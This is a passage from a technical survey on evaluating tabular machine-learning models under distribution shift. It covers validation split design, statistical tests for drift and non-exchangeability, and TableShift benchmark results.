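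XGBoost's lead over the MLPs was smaller on later test rows than on random ones in six of the eight datasets. Scores also generally varied more between runs on the later rows. TabR-S looked better on random splits, where it beat the plain MLP on two datasets and XGBoost on the weather prediction dataset. A random split could therefore lead a company to expect too much of both XGBoost and TabR-S.

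Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to drift, or may benefit more from time-based leakage in a random split. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also changed both the validation and test rows, and later work suggests that the choice of validation rows affects results independently of the test rows.

### Validation rows and test rows

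Analysts usually split a table twice. The outer split sets aside test rows, which they use only for the final score. The inner split divides the remaining rows into training rows, which the model learns from, and validation rows, which the analyst uses to choose the model's settings. Many programs also use the validation rows for early stopping, which ends training once the validation error stops improving.

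If the test rows come from a later period, it seems natural to choose the validation rows by date as well. TabReD uses the oldest rows for training, the next for validation and the newest for testing. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept TabReD's later test set but chose the validation rows at random from everything before it.

All 11 models improved on average across the eight datasets, by between 0.7% and 4.3%, with a mean of 2.17%. These percentages combine increases in AUC for yes-or-no labels with decreases in root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size, for numerical labels. Not every model improved on every dataset. The AUC of TabR, a model of the same type as TabR-S, fell from 0.844 to 0.815 on a dataset of loan defaults.

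Cai and Ye attribute part of the improvement to a shorter training lag, the time between the newest training rows and the test period. When the validation rows come from the most recent months, the model isn't trained on the rows that are probably most similar to the test rows. To measure this effect, they compared training sets closer to and further from the test period, keeping the validation and test rows the same. The more recent training rows improved results by an average of 1.62% across three models.

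Most of that gain comes from Sberbank Housing, a dataset of Russian property prices, on which the three models' errors fell by 5% to 14%. The gain may be large there because property prices follow a trend, so old prices quickly become misleading. Averaged over the other seven datasets, each model improved by only 0.4% to 0.5%, and all three became slightly worse at predicting the weather. Training on recent rows therefore helps on some datasets, but the gain on a typical table will probably be smaller than 1.62%.

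Their other explanation is validation bias. In TabReD's split, the validation rows come immediately after the training rows, while the test rows come later and may have drifted further. Settings that work well a month ahead may work less well six months ahead. Cai and Ye tested this by changing only the validation rows. Results improved by an average of 0.59% when the distance between the training and validation rows was closer to the distance between the training and test rows.

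Cai and Ye then designed a split to reduce both problems. It uses the oldest rows for validation and trains on everything after them, up to the test period. This assumes that data from before the training period differ from the training data about as much as data from after it do. When they tested the assumption by reversing the direction of validation without changing the training lag, results became 0.91% worse on average, a smaller loss than the 1.62% gained from recent training rows. The assumption failed worst on Sberbank Housing and a dataset of shop offers, whose rows are the most unevenly distributed over time.

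Overall, the new split improved on TabReD's by 2.18%, almost exactly as much as random validation did. The plain MLP improved by 3.5%, but more than half of this came from the loan-default dataset, where its AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.55. Both values are close to chance, and Cai and Ye warn that the plain MLP's results on this dataset are not comparable with those of better models.

They prefer their split to random validation mainly because its results vary less. Compared with TabReD's split, their split increased the standard deviation of the scores by 17%, while random validation increased it by 154%. But the figure for random validation covers three different divisions of the rows with 15 seeds each, whereas the other splits use one division and vary only the seed, so some of the extra variation comes from how they made the comparison. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal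 Tabular Data* (2025) later adopted the new split for its experiments on TabReD.

Labels that arrive slowly limit what any of these splits can do. Hand's bank, for example, could not have trained on last month's loans, because their outcomes were not yet known. If its analysts ignored this delay when testing on old data, they would overestimate how well the model could perform in practice.

Random validation improved XGBoost by 1.8% but MLP-PLR by only 0.7%. XGBoost's lead over the MLPs may therefore have shrunk on later rows partly because TabReD's validation split suited XGBoost poorly, rather than entirely because of drift in the test rows.

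### Why the test rows must still be later

Random validation can lead to a better model for future data without giving a good estimate of how well that model will perform. In every comparison, Cai and Ye tested the model on rows later than all the training and validation rows. If they had chosen the test rows at random too, they could not have known whether the model had become better at predicting later rows.

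Suppose a lender tries both methods. The model it selects with validation by date has an AUC of 0.74 on the validation rows and 0.71 on the following year's loans. The model it selects with random validation has an AUC of 0.79 on the validation rows and 0.73 on the following year's loans. The lender should use the second model but expect an AUC of 0.73, not 0.79. Choosing a model only requires validation scores that rank the candidates correctly, but a test score has to be close to the true value.

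Validation by date can still be better for ranking candidate models. *Time to Split* (2025) tested recommender systems, which predict what a user will choose next, and measured how closely the ranking of models on validation data matched their ranking on a later test period. Validation by date gave the closest match, though the alternatives were only slightly behind. Its drawback, which Cai and Ye identified, is that the newest rows are not available for training.

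Cross-validation largely avoids this trade-off. For temporal tasks, *Beyond IID* divides the training period into eight intervals and uses each in turn for validation. It averages the predictions of the eight models, seven of which were trained on the newest interval. For grouped tasks, it keeps each group together in the inner splits.

BeyondArena compared these inner splits with random ones on the same outer test rows, using a linear model, LightGBM and ExtraTrees, which averages many randomised decision trees. The inner splits that matched the task gave better results in almost all cases. The linear model and LightGBM improved considerably, while ExtraTrees hardly changed. The overall ranking of the models was the same with either type of split (Kendall's τ = 1.00).

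This result differs from the one on TabReD, where random validation had a large advantage because the original split kept the newest rows before the test period out of every model's training data. In BeyondArena, most of the averaged models train on the newest rows under either method, so the remaining difference probably comes from the benefit of validation rows that resemble the test task. The evidence is limited because the experiment used only three models and one outer split per dataset.

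An analyst can choose the settings and then retrain one model on all available rows instead of averaging several models. This also uses the newest rows, but it leaves no validation rows for early stopping, so the analyst has to set the length of training based on earlier runs. *Beyond IID* describes the best way to combine tuning, early stopping and retraining as an open question. The tabular foundation models in BeyondArena avoid this problem because they run without tuning or early stopping.

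### How many splits to use

Small tables need more rounds of cross-validation, because settings can easily look good on a few validation rows by luck. For tables with fewer than 500 training rows, BeyondArena runs five-fold cross-validation five times, dividing the training data differently each time. On small tables with i.i.d. tasks, this gave better test results than a single round of eight-fold cross-validation for all four models compared.

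BeyondArena uses up to 60 outer splits per dataset, which takes a lot of compute. *Beyond IID* reports that a single split per dataset is enough to reproduce the average ranking across the whole benchmark. Using a single split changes a model's win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, by less than one percentage point on average, but by more than 20 points on several individual datasets.

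The maintainers therefore also offer a version that uses more splits on the datasets with the least stable rankings. It takes about a fifth as much computation as the full benchmark and keeps the average change in win rate below ten points on every dataset. An analyst with only one table cannot rely on errors averaging out over 142 datasets, and should test on several periods or several sets of held-out groups where possible.

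## Statistical tests for dependent or shifted rows

To choose a split, an analyst needs to know whether the order of the rows matters and whether new rows will resemble the old ones. Statistical tests can partly answer both questions. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, here either that the rows of one table are exchangeable or that two tables come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Analysts often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, which gives a false alarm in up to 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true.

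### Nearest neighbours and row order

Rows that are close together in a file tend to have similar features when the population drifts during data collection or when the file lists each patient's admissions together. *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023) presents a test for this pattern that needs the original row order but no date column.

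For each row, the test finds the $k$ rows with the most similar features, wherever they are in the file. The default is $k = 10$. It then records how many positions apart each row $i$ and its neighbour $j$ are, $|i - j|$. If order doesn't matter, these distances should look like the distances between randomly chosen pairs. In a table of $N$ rows, the share of all pairs that are at most $d$ positions apart is

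$$B(d) = \sum_{d'=1}^{d} \frac{2(N-d')}{N(N-1)} .$$

The test statistic $T$ is the largest difference, over all $d$, between $B(d)$ and the share of neighbour pairs that are at most $d$ positions apart. With 1,000 rows, 19% of all pairs are within 100 positions of each other. If 30% of the neighbour pairs are within 100 positions, $T$ is at least 0.11.

To check whether $T$ is unusually large, the test repeatedly shuffles the row order and recomputes $T$. This takes little compute because shuffling doesn't change which rows have similar features. Cummings and colleagues use only 25 shuffles and fit a smooth curve to the resulting values of $T$. Just counting the shuffles with a $T$ at least as large as the original could not give a p-value below 1/26, or about 4%, so any smaller p-value depends on how well the curve fits.

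Over 50 repetitions, the nearest-neighbour test reliably distinguished three kinds of simulated table from shuffled copies. Each table had 1,000 rows and two columns. In the first kind, the averages drifted gradually. In the second, the spread increased by half midway through the file. In the third, each row depended on the previous three, without any drift. A standard test for correlation between successive rows missed the change in spread, because adjacent rows were no more related than usual before or after the change. The nearest-neighbour test also detected a run of 250 aeroplane pictures in the middle of 2,500 otherwise random images.

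None of these experiments used a real table. Tables often mix numbers with categories, and the result then depends on how the analyst measures similarity between rows. If one column is income in dollars and another is age in years, income will almost entirely determine which rows count as neighbours unless the analyst rescales the columns.

The test also misses dependence that has nothing to do with row order, such as that between one patient's admissions in a shuffled file.

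### Betting against exchangeability

The nearest-neighbour test works on a complete dataset. If rows keep arriving, an analyst may want to test again after each one, but false alarms accumulate when an ordinary test is repeated at the 5% level. Sixty monthly tests would produce three false alarms on average if nothing changed. A conformal test martingale avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets.

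The method gives every row a score for how unusual it looks compared with the rows so far. Vovk uses the distance to the nearest row with the same label, divided by the distance to the nearest row with a different label. Any score will do, provided that it doesn't depend on the order of the rows. When row $t$ arrives, the method computes scores $s_1, \dots, s_t$ for all the rows so far and then the conformal p-value

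$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t : s_i > s_t\} + \theta_t\, \#\{i \le t : s_i = s_t\}}{t},$$

where $\theta_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the 20th loan looks stranger than all 19 before it, no score is higher and only its own score is equal, so $p_{20} = \theta_{20}/20$, which is at most 0.05.

If the rows are exchangeable, the newest row's score is equally likely to have any rank among the first $t$ scores. Its p-value is therefore equally likely to fall in each of $t$ intervals of width $1/t$, and $\theta_t$ spreads it evenly within the interval, so $p_t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, $p_t$ depends on the order of the first $t$ rows, but reordering those rows doesn't change later p-values.

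A gambler can now bet that the p-values are not uniform. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by $f(p_t)$ after each row, where $f$ is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The bet is then fair, since the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average when the rows are exchangeable. A simple choice is

$$f(p) = 2(1-p),$$

which pays out when p-values are small. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.9. Five in a row multiply it by $1.9^5 \approx 24.8$.

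If a gambler's stake starts at 1, never goes below zero and changes only through fair bets, Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches $c$ to at most $1/c$. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, a gambler who stopped there would finish with an average stake above 1, so the bets would not be fair. On exchangeable data, the stake therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however long the gambler plays and however often anyone checks it. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) suggests 20 and 100 as convenient thresholds.

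But the bet $2(1-p)$ would work badly in practice. A single p-value of 0.95 multiplies the stake by 0.1, which would cut a stake of 24.8 to about 2.5. With uniform p-values, the logarithm of the stake changes by $\ln 2 - 1 \approx -0.31$ per row on average, so after 100 exchangeable rows a stake that started at 1 would typically be below $10^{-13}$. If the data then changed and every p-value became 0.05, the stake would take about 48 rows to get back to 1.

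Practical versions use more cautious bets and adjust them to earlier p-values. Vovk tested 740 absences recorded at a Brazilian courier company between 2007 and 2010. His method divided the interval from 0 to 1 into ten bins and bet more on bins that had already received many p-values. The final stake was 100.5, compared with 0.008 when he shuffled the rows. The evidence appeared only after about the 650th absence. With more columns and other settings, the final stake was 3,447, but the guarantee holds only for a strategy chosen in advance, not for the best of several. An analyst who tries several strategies can keep the guarantee by averaging their stakes, since the average of several fair bets is also fair.

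A change in the data can produce large p-values instead of small ones. If measurement noise falls over time, for example, new rows look more typical than earlier ones and their p-values are close to 1. Fedorova and colleagues tested a satellite dataset with 6,435 rows and 36 features. After 1,000 rows, a betting strategy that gains only from small p-values had a stake of 0.013, while one that estimated the whole distribution of past p-values had reached $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. The first strategy's stake also passed 100 by the end of the file.

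In *Betting on Moments*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) also bets on changes in the spread and skewness of the p-values. He tested this on a table of 6,497 wines, whose published file lists all the reds before the whites. With the first 1,599 rows as the starting set, a strategy that bet on the average, spread and skewness together reached a stake of about $10^{89}$ in the original order, but only about $10^{51}$ when he kept red before white and shuffled the wines within each colour. The order within each colour therefore mattered too, which a comparison of red with white wines would not have shown.

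When the rows were fully shuffled, this strategy and six others lost nearly all their money, with final stakes between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-19}$. To limit such losses, Hallberg Szabadváry divides the initial stake equally among five versions of a strategy, one of which never bets, so the total can't fall below one fifth of the initial stake. A strategy divided this way also did better with the rows in their original order, reaching about $10^{100}$.

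He also measured how quickly the method detects a change. He trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict the quality of white wines and then gave it red ones. Its average error rose from 0.49 to 0.81 quality points. With a threshold of 100, the median alarm came at the 86th red wine for a strategy that bet only on the average p-value, and at the 83rd for one that also bet on the spread. The score was the model's prediction error, so the method needed each wine's true quality soon after the prediction. Hand's bank waits two years for repayment records, so it would receive the alarm two years late.

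### Comparing two tables one column at a time

An analyst often has two tables, such as last year's applications and this month's, and wants to know whether they come from the same distribution. The simplest approach is to compare them one column at a time.

For a numerical column, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of rows at or below each value $z$. If $F_P$ and $F_Q$ are these shares in the old and new tables, the statistic is the largest difference between them:

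$$D = \sup_z |F_P(z) - F_Q(z)| .$$

If 40% of last year's applicants earned less than 30,000 and 46% of this month's do, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic $D$, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is at least 0.06. With 1,000 rows in each table, the test rejects equality at the 5% level when $D$ is above about 0.061, so this gap alone is slightly too small. For a categorical column, the chi-squared test compares the count in each category with the count expected if both tables had the same proportions.

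Lenders often use the population stability index instead. It divides a column into bins and compares the share of rows in each bin, $p_i$ in the old table and $q_i$ in the new one:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} .$$

Suppose that 50%, 30% and 20% of last year's applicants fell into three income bins, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The first bin contributes $-0.10 \times \ln 0.8 = 0.022$, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes $0.10 \times \ln 1.5 = 0.041$. The population stability index is the sum of these, about 0.063. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change.

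The index measures the size of a change but not whether it could be due to chance. In this example, it is 0.063 whether each table has 100 rows or 1,000, but the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.21 for 100 rows and about 2 in 10 million for 1,000. With ten bins and 100 rows per table, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so analysts using the rule of thumb would often find a change where there was none. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the tables, so analysts usually merge bins to avoid this.

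An analyst who tests 200 unchanged columns at the 5% level will get ten false alarms on average. If the columns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is above 99.99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the analyst flags a column only if its p-value is below 0.00025. This keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. With 1,000 rows in each table, a column's Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic must now exceed about 0.095 instead of 0.061.

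### Comparing all columns at once

Tests on single columns miss changes in how columns relate to each other. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) drew two tables, each with two columns and 50,000 rows, from normal distributions. The columns were uncorrelated in one table and had a correlation of 0.2 in the other. Each column had the same distribution in both tables, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each column gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60.

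Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It uses a kernel $\kappa(x, x')$, a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 for very different ones. For $m$ old rows $x_i$ and $n$ new rows $x'_j$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \kappa(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \kappa(x'_i, x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} \kappa(x_i, x'_j).$$

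The estimate adds the average similarities within each table and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.58 within the tables and 0.55 between them, the estimate is $0.60 + 0.58 - 1.10 = 0.08$. When both tables come from the same distribution, its expected value is zero. A permutation test pools the rows of both tables, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the resulting estimate is at least as large as the observed one. The computation grows with the square of the number of rows.

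Alternatively, the analyst can train a classifier to tell the tables apart. Competitors in data-science contests call this adversarial validation and use it to check whether the organisers' test set resembles the training set. The analyst marks the old rows 0 and the new rows 1, trains a classifier on half of each table, and tests it on the other half. If the tables come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on the held-out rows. Suppose there are 500 held-out rows from each table, and the classifier labels 540 of the 1,000 correctly. Guessing would get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8, so the p-value is about 0.01.

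A classifier trained to distinguish training rows from test rows handles mixed column types well if it is a gradient-boosted decision tree (GBDT) model, and the columns it relies on most show where the tables differ. The same classifier can supply importance weights for retraining. The analyst must first remove dates, row numbers and similar columns, because they would separate the tables perfectly without revealing anything useful.

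A classifier two-sample test can also give false positives when entities repeat. Suppose two hospitals treat the same kinds of patients, and each patient has ten admissions. A random split puts some of each patient's admissions in both the training and test halves, so the classifier can learn which patients belong to which hospital, and the test can report a difference between the populations that doesn't exist. The analyst should instead keep all of a patient's admissions in the same half and calculate significance from the number of patients rather than admissions.

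### Detection rates in experiments

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early comparison of these tests. They used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), and added noise to the test images, rotated or shifted them, or removed images of one class. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of test images, and ran every test at the 5% level on five random splits.

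Rabanser and colleagues tested for shift using the raw pixels and several shorter summaries of each image. One summary was the set of class probabilities predicted by a classifier already trained to recognise the images. They ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability and applied the Bonferroni correction. Another summary came from an untrained autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input. They ran maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on at most 1,000 test images because it requires a lot of computation. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

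| Method | 100 test images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD, raw pixels | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Tests on the predicted probabilities gave the best results overall, and separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did poorly with few images, partly because it had to use half of them for training. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. With the predicted probabilities, 20 images were enough to detect just over half of the large shifts, but detecting the same share of the small ones took 10,000.

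These rankings may not carry over to tables. Summarising an image's pixels helps a great deal because there are hundreds or thousands of them and a single pixel means little. It may help less on a lending table with 20 columns that each mean something. Testing predictions has one clear advantage on tables too, because any deployed model already produces them.

It also has a theoretical basis under label shift, where the distribution of the features can change only because the label proportions do. The change in predictions can still be small. In the lender's label-shift example, a six-point rise in the default rate moved the average prediction by only half a point, because income predicts default poorly. The lender would need about 3,500 applicants from each period for a 50% chance of detecting that half-point change at the 5% level.

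### Changes in the model's explanations

A test on the features may raise an alarm about a column that the model never uses, while a test on predictions may miss changes that cancel out. A further approach tests the contribution of each column to the predictions. It uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the columns. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of column $j$ is

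$$S_j(x) = a_j(x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $a_j$ is the column's coefficient and $\mu_j$ its average in the training data. An unused column has a coefficient of zero, so it contributes nothing however much it changes.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann et al., 2023) detects shift by computing a model's Shapley values for held-out training data and for new rows, then training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the model uses the features the same way on both. Because each row's Shapley values add up to its prediction minus a constant, any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of Shapley values.

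The distribution of feature contributions can change even when the distribution of predictions does not. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with a model that adds two columns. In training, the first column ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The sums have the same distribution as before, so a test on predictions detects no shift, although the contributions of both columns have changed. But if the label is still the sum of the two columns, the model remains exactly right, and a test on contributions would flag a harmless shift.

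In the 2022 experiment with correlated columns, the label was the product of the two columns plus noise. Tests on single columns detected no shift, but tests on the contributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. A test on the predictions would also have detected the shift, since the average product rises from 0 to 0.2 along with the correlation. The experiment therefore shows an advantage of testing contributions over testing columns separately, but not over testing predictions.

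Mougan and colleagues later compared detectors based on features, predictions and contributions on simulated tables, and found contributions the most sensitive to a change in correlation. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up the effects of separate columns and so can hardly detect a change in correlation from raw features. Boosted trees could detect it, so a stronger classifier would have been a fairer test of the raw features.

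They also tried the detector on American census data. They trained a GBDT on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then compared its explanations on that data with its explanations on 2018 data from California and other places. The explanations differed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. This ordering is plausible, but they did not test whether accuracy fell more where the explanations changed more.

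### Shifts the tests miss and shifts that don't matter

A test on features alone cannot detect pure concept shift, such as the rise in low earners' default rate from 25% to 37% in the lender's example. It raises an alarm no more often than it would if nothing had changed. Tests on predictions or explanations have the same limit, because a fixed model computes both from the features. Mougan and colleagues state that this limit applies to their detector. Explanations do reveal a concept shift in one example in their 2022 paper, but that example compares the original model with a second one trained on new labels.

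The change is easy to detect with labels. Among 500 low earners from each year, defaults would rise from 125 to 185, a difference of about four standard errors. The analyst can also include the label as a column when computing MMD or training the classifier that compares the two tables.

Large tables cause the opposite problem. With a million rows in each table, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.2 percentage points. Almost any two months of real applications differ by that much. Rabanser and colleagues had assumed that MNIST's published split was i.i.d., but their tests detected a shift. They traced it partly to the digit 6, which tilts slightly to the right in the training images. The p-value for the sixes was $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, yet they judged the difference harmless to the classifier. A small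 p-value is strong evidence that a difference exists, but estimating its effect on the model requires labels or further assumptions.

A large p-value does not show that the data are i.i.d. The test may have had too few rows to detect a violation. With 100 test images, for example, Rabanser and colleagues' best method detected only 14% of small shifts. The test may also have been designed for a different kind of violation. Cummings and colleagues consider it impossible to detect every kind, so their test targets one common pattern. If the analyst knows that patients recur or that the model will be used next year, a grouped or temporal split is the right choice whatever the p-value.

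## How much accuracy is lost under shift

Measuring how much accuracy a model loses under shift requires labelled rows from both $P$ and $Q$. TableShift (Gardner et al., 2023), the first large study of tabular models under distribution shift, provides such rows for 15 tasks.

### TableShift's 15 tasks

Each task is a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a child has a raised blood lead level. Gardner and colleagues split each dataset by the values of one column, such as region or type of insurance. They used rows with some of those values for the training, validation and in-distribution test sets, and rows with the remaining values for the out-of-distribution test set.

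The study compared 19 methods. Nine were ordinary models: three boosted-tree programs, a plain MLP and five more elaborate neural networks. The other ten were training methods meant to withstand shift. Each method had 100 tuning trials per task, and the final model was the one with the best accuracy on validation rows from $P$. No method used any rows from $Q$, labeled or unlabeled, before the final test, so the results show how models perform in a new setting before anyone adapts them to it.

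The table lists eight of the tasks. It gives the shift gap, in percentage points, for either XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever had the higher validation accuracy.

| Task | Training rows → deployment rows | Positive labels | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student answers next exercise correctly | About 700 schools → 10 other schools | 69.5% → 43.7% | −34.49 |
| Repayment of home-equity credit | Divided by an outside estimate of risk | 25.5% → 56.9% | −22.58 |
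| Public health insurance | People without → with a disability | 22.4% → 63.6% | −14.46 |
| College has a low completion rate | Most types of college → six other types | 12.7% → 31.1% | −11.16 |
| Raised blood lead in children | Better-off → poor families | 2.9% → 8.0% | −5.12 |
| Hypertension | Normal or low → high body-mass index | 40.2% → 58.4% | −4.36 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Rest of the US → the South | 80.4% → 75.4% | −2.58 |
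| Income of at least $56,000 | Other regions → New England | 32.1% → 39.8% | −1.25 |

The median gap over all 15 tasks is −5.1 points. Eleven of the gaps are between −1.25 and −6.3 points, so the losses above ten points come from only four tasks.

### Changes in the label proportions

Those four tasks also have the largest changes in the share of positive labels. Across all tasks and models, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the size of the gap and the squared change in label proportions. The relationship is loose, since the share of positive labels rose by about 18 points in both the college and hypertension tasks, but the college gap was more than twice as large.

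Part of the relationship is arithmetic. In the lead task, all 12 methods that could run scored 97.1% in distribution and 92.0% out of distribution. These are exactly the shares of children without raised lead in the two groups, so a program that answered "no" for every child would get the same scores. The 5.1-point gap reflects the higher rate of raised lead among poor children, and is not evidence that any model lost an ability to find affected children.

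The same thing happened in the home-equity task, where the accuracies of 8 of the 12 methods matched the shares of negative labels in the two test sets, 74.5% and 43.1%. The published gap of −22.58 points is for LightGBM, whose accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.1%. Predicting the negative label for every example would have been more accurate on both test sets.

LightGBM lost real predictive skill on the school task. Its advantage over a constant answer fell from 24 points in the training schools to 3 in the ten new schools. In the training schools, its accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 69.5% for always answering "correct". In the new schools, it was 59.1%, compared with 56.3% for always answering "incorrect". Some of the original advantage may have come from recognising schools and students, because each row is one submitted answer and the in-distribution test rows come from the same schools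 as the training rows. A grouped split within those 700 schools would probably have given a lower in-distribution score and a smaller gap.

Gardner and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy and the change in label proportions. It explained over 99% of the variance, but many methods had nearly identical scores on the same task, so the evidence comes from 15 shifts rather than some 200 independent results. The regression also needs the label proportions in $Q$, which a lender or hospital would not know on the first day of using a model.

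TableShift found no clear link between the loss in accuracy and its measures of covariate and concept shift. But its measure of concept shift compares a neural network's internal activations on the two test sets. Like a test on predictions, this comparison cannot detect pure concept shift, so TableShift does not show how much of each loss came from concept shift.

### Whether better models stay better

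In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and models. Gardner and colleagues concluded that improving a model's in-distribution accuracy will probably improve its accuracy under shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same relationship for nine foundation models on three of TableShift's datasets, with shift gaps of 0.003 to 0.060.

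In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can correlate strongly across tasks simply because some tasks are easier than others. Most methods scored about 97% in distribution and 96% out of distribution on unemployment, compared with about 67% and 60% on hypertension. These differences between tasks would produce a strong correlation even if the ranking of the models within each task were random.

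The best model on $P$ for a particular task is sometimes, but not always, the best on $Q$. On the college data, CatBoost was the most accurate on both, with 95.7% on $P$ and 88.5% on $Q$. On the home-equity data, it was less accurate than most other methods on $P$, at 72.7%, but by far the most accurate on $Q$, at 58.2%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared models within single shifts and found much weaker correlations where $P(Y \mid X)$ had changed.

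No method consistently beat boosted trees. CatBoost did best overall. Its out-of-distribution accuracy averaged 99.4% of the highest that any method achieved on each task. XGBoost averaged 96.4%, but more than half of the difference comes from the home-equity task.

### Did the robust methods narrow the gap?

Gardner and colleagues found weak evidence that some of the methods designed for shift reduce the gap, but only by lowering in-distribution accuracy. One of these methods is group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation that concentrates training on the domain with the highest current loss. Across the tasks with several training domains, it averaged 83.2% accuracy in distribution and 79.1% out of distribution, a gap of −4.1 points. A plain MLP averaged 84.5% and 77.4%, a gap of −7.1 points.

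These averages cover different tasks. The MLP's average includes the school task, which has the largest gap in the benchmark. Group DRO's average excludes it because the 700 training schools made the method impractical to run. The averages for six domain-generalisation methods, including CORAL and VREx, exclude it for the same reason. These methods try to learn patterns that hold across all the training domains. The next table uses the published accuracies for the nine tasks that all of these methods completed.

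| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | −3.5 |
| Plain MLP | 83.5% | 79.5% | −4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | −4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 77.7% | −4.7 |
| VREx | 78.6% | 72.0% | −6.6 |

In a like-for-like comparison, group DRO did not reduce the gap, and all six domain-generalisation methods had a larger average gap than the plain MLP and lower accuracy on both test sets. In a smaller experiment, Gardner and colleagues combined group DRO with three stronger neural networks on five tasks and found little or no evidence of a smaller gap.

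This result is disappointing for methods that require more information than ordinary training. The analyst has to know in advance which column will shift and have data from at least two of its values. But most of the methods came from work on images and text, and the tests cover only nine tasks, several of which had small accuracy losses to begin with.

### Choosing tasks that show a gap

TableShift cannot show how often shift lowers accuracy, because it includes only tasks where accuracy fell. Gardner and colleagues started with splits that matched a plausible use and kept those where tuned boosted trees lost at least one point of accuracy. Where no split was obvious, they held out each value of a column in turn and kept the value that caused the largest drop.

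The sepsis task shows the effect of this rule. The data come from two hospitals, and training on one and testing on the other produced no gap for the tuned models. The benchmark instead trains on patients who have spent up to 47 hours in intensive care and tests on those who have stayed longer, which gives a gap of −6.05 points. The hospital result does not appear in the final list of tasks.

Selecting the largest of several measured gaps can also exaggerate the loss. If a model truly loses two points in each of ten regions, and random error gives each measured loss a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the largest measured loss will average about 4.3 points. This bias hardly affects the census tasks, whose test sets have tens of thousands of rows or more, but it could matter for small datasets. The voting task has only 520 in-distribution test rows. Its gap of −2.58 points has a standard error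 of 1.6, so the 95% confidence interval, about −5.7 to +0.6, includes zero.

Selecting tasks this way is reasonable for comparing methods, since researchers can only test whether a method reduces the gap on tasks that have one. But it means the median loss of 5.1 points is not a forecast of the loss at an ordinary lender or hospital.

### Relative regret

An accuracy gap can mean that the model no longer suits the new population, or that the new population is harder for any model to predict, as in the lending example.

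Liu and colleagues separate these cases by comparing the model with the best one that could be trained on $Q$. Let $f_P$ be the model trained on $P$, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models under consideration, such as all XGBoost models, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(Y, f_P(X))\right]}{\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(Y, f(X))\right]} - 1 .$$

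The numerator is the error rate of the old model in the new setting, and the denominator is the lowest error rate any model in the class could achieve there. In the lending example both are 21%, so the relative regret is zero. If a model trained on the new applicants could reduce the error to 14%, the relative regret would be $0.21/0.14 - 1 = 50\%$.

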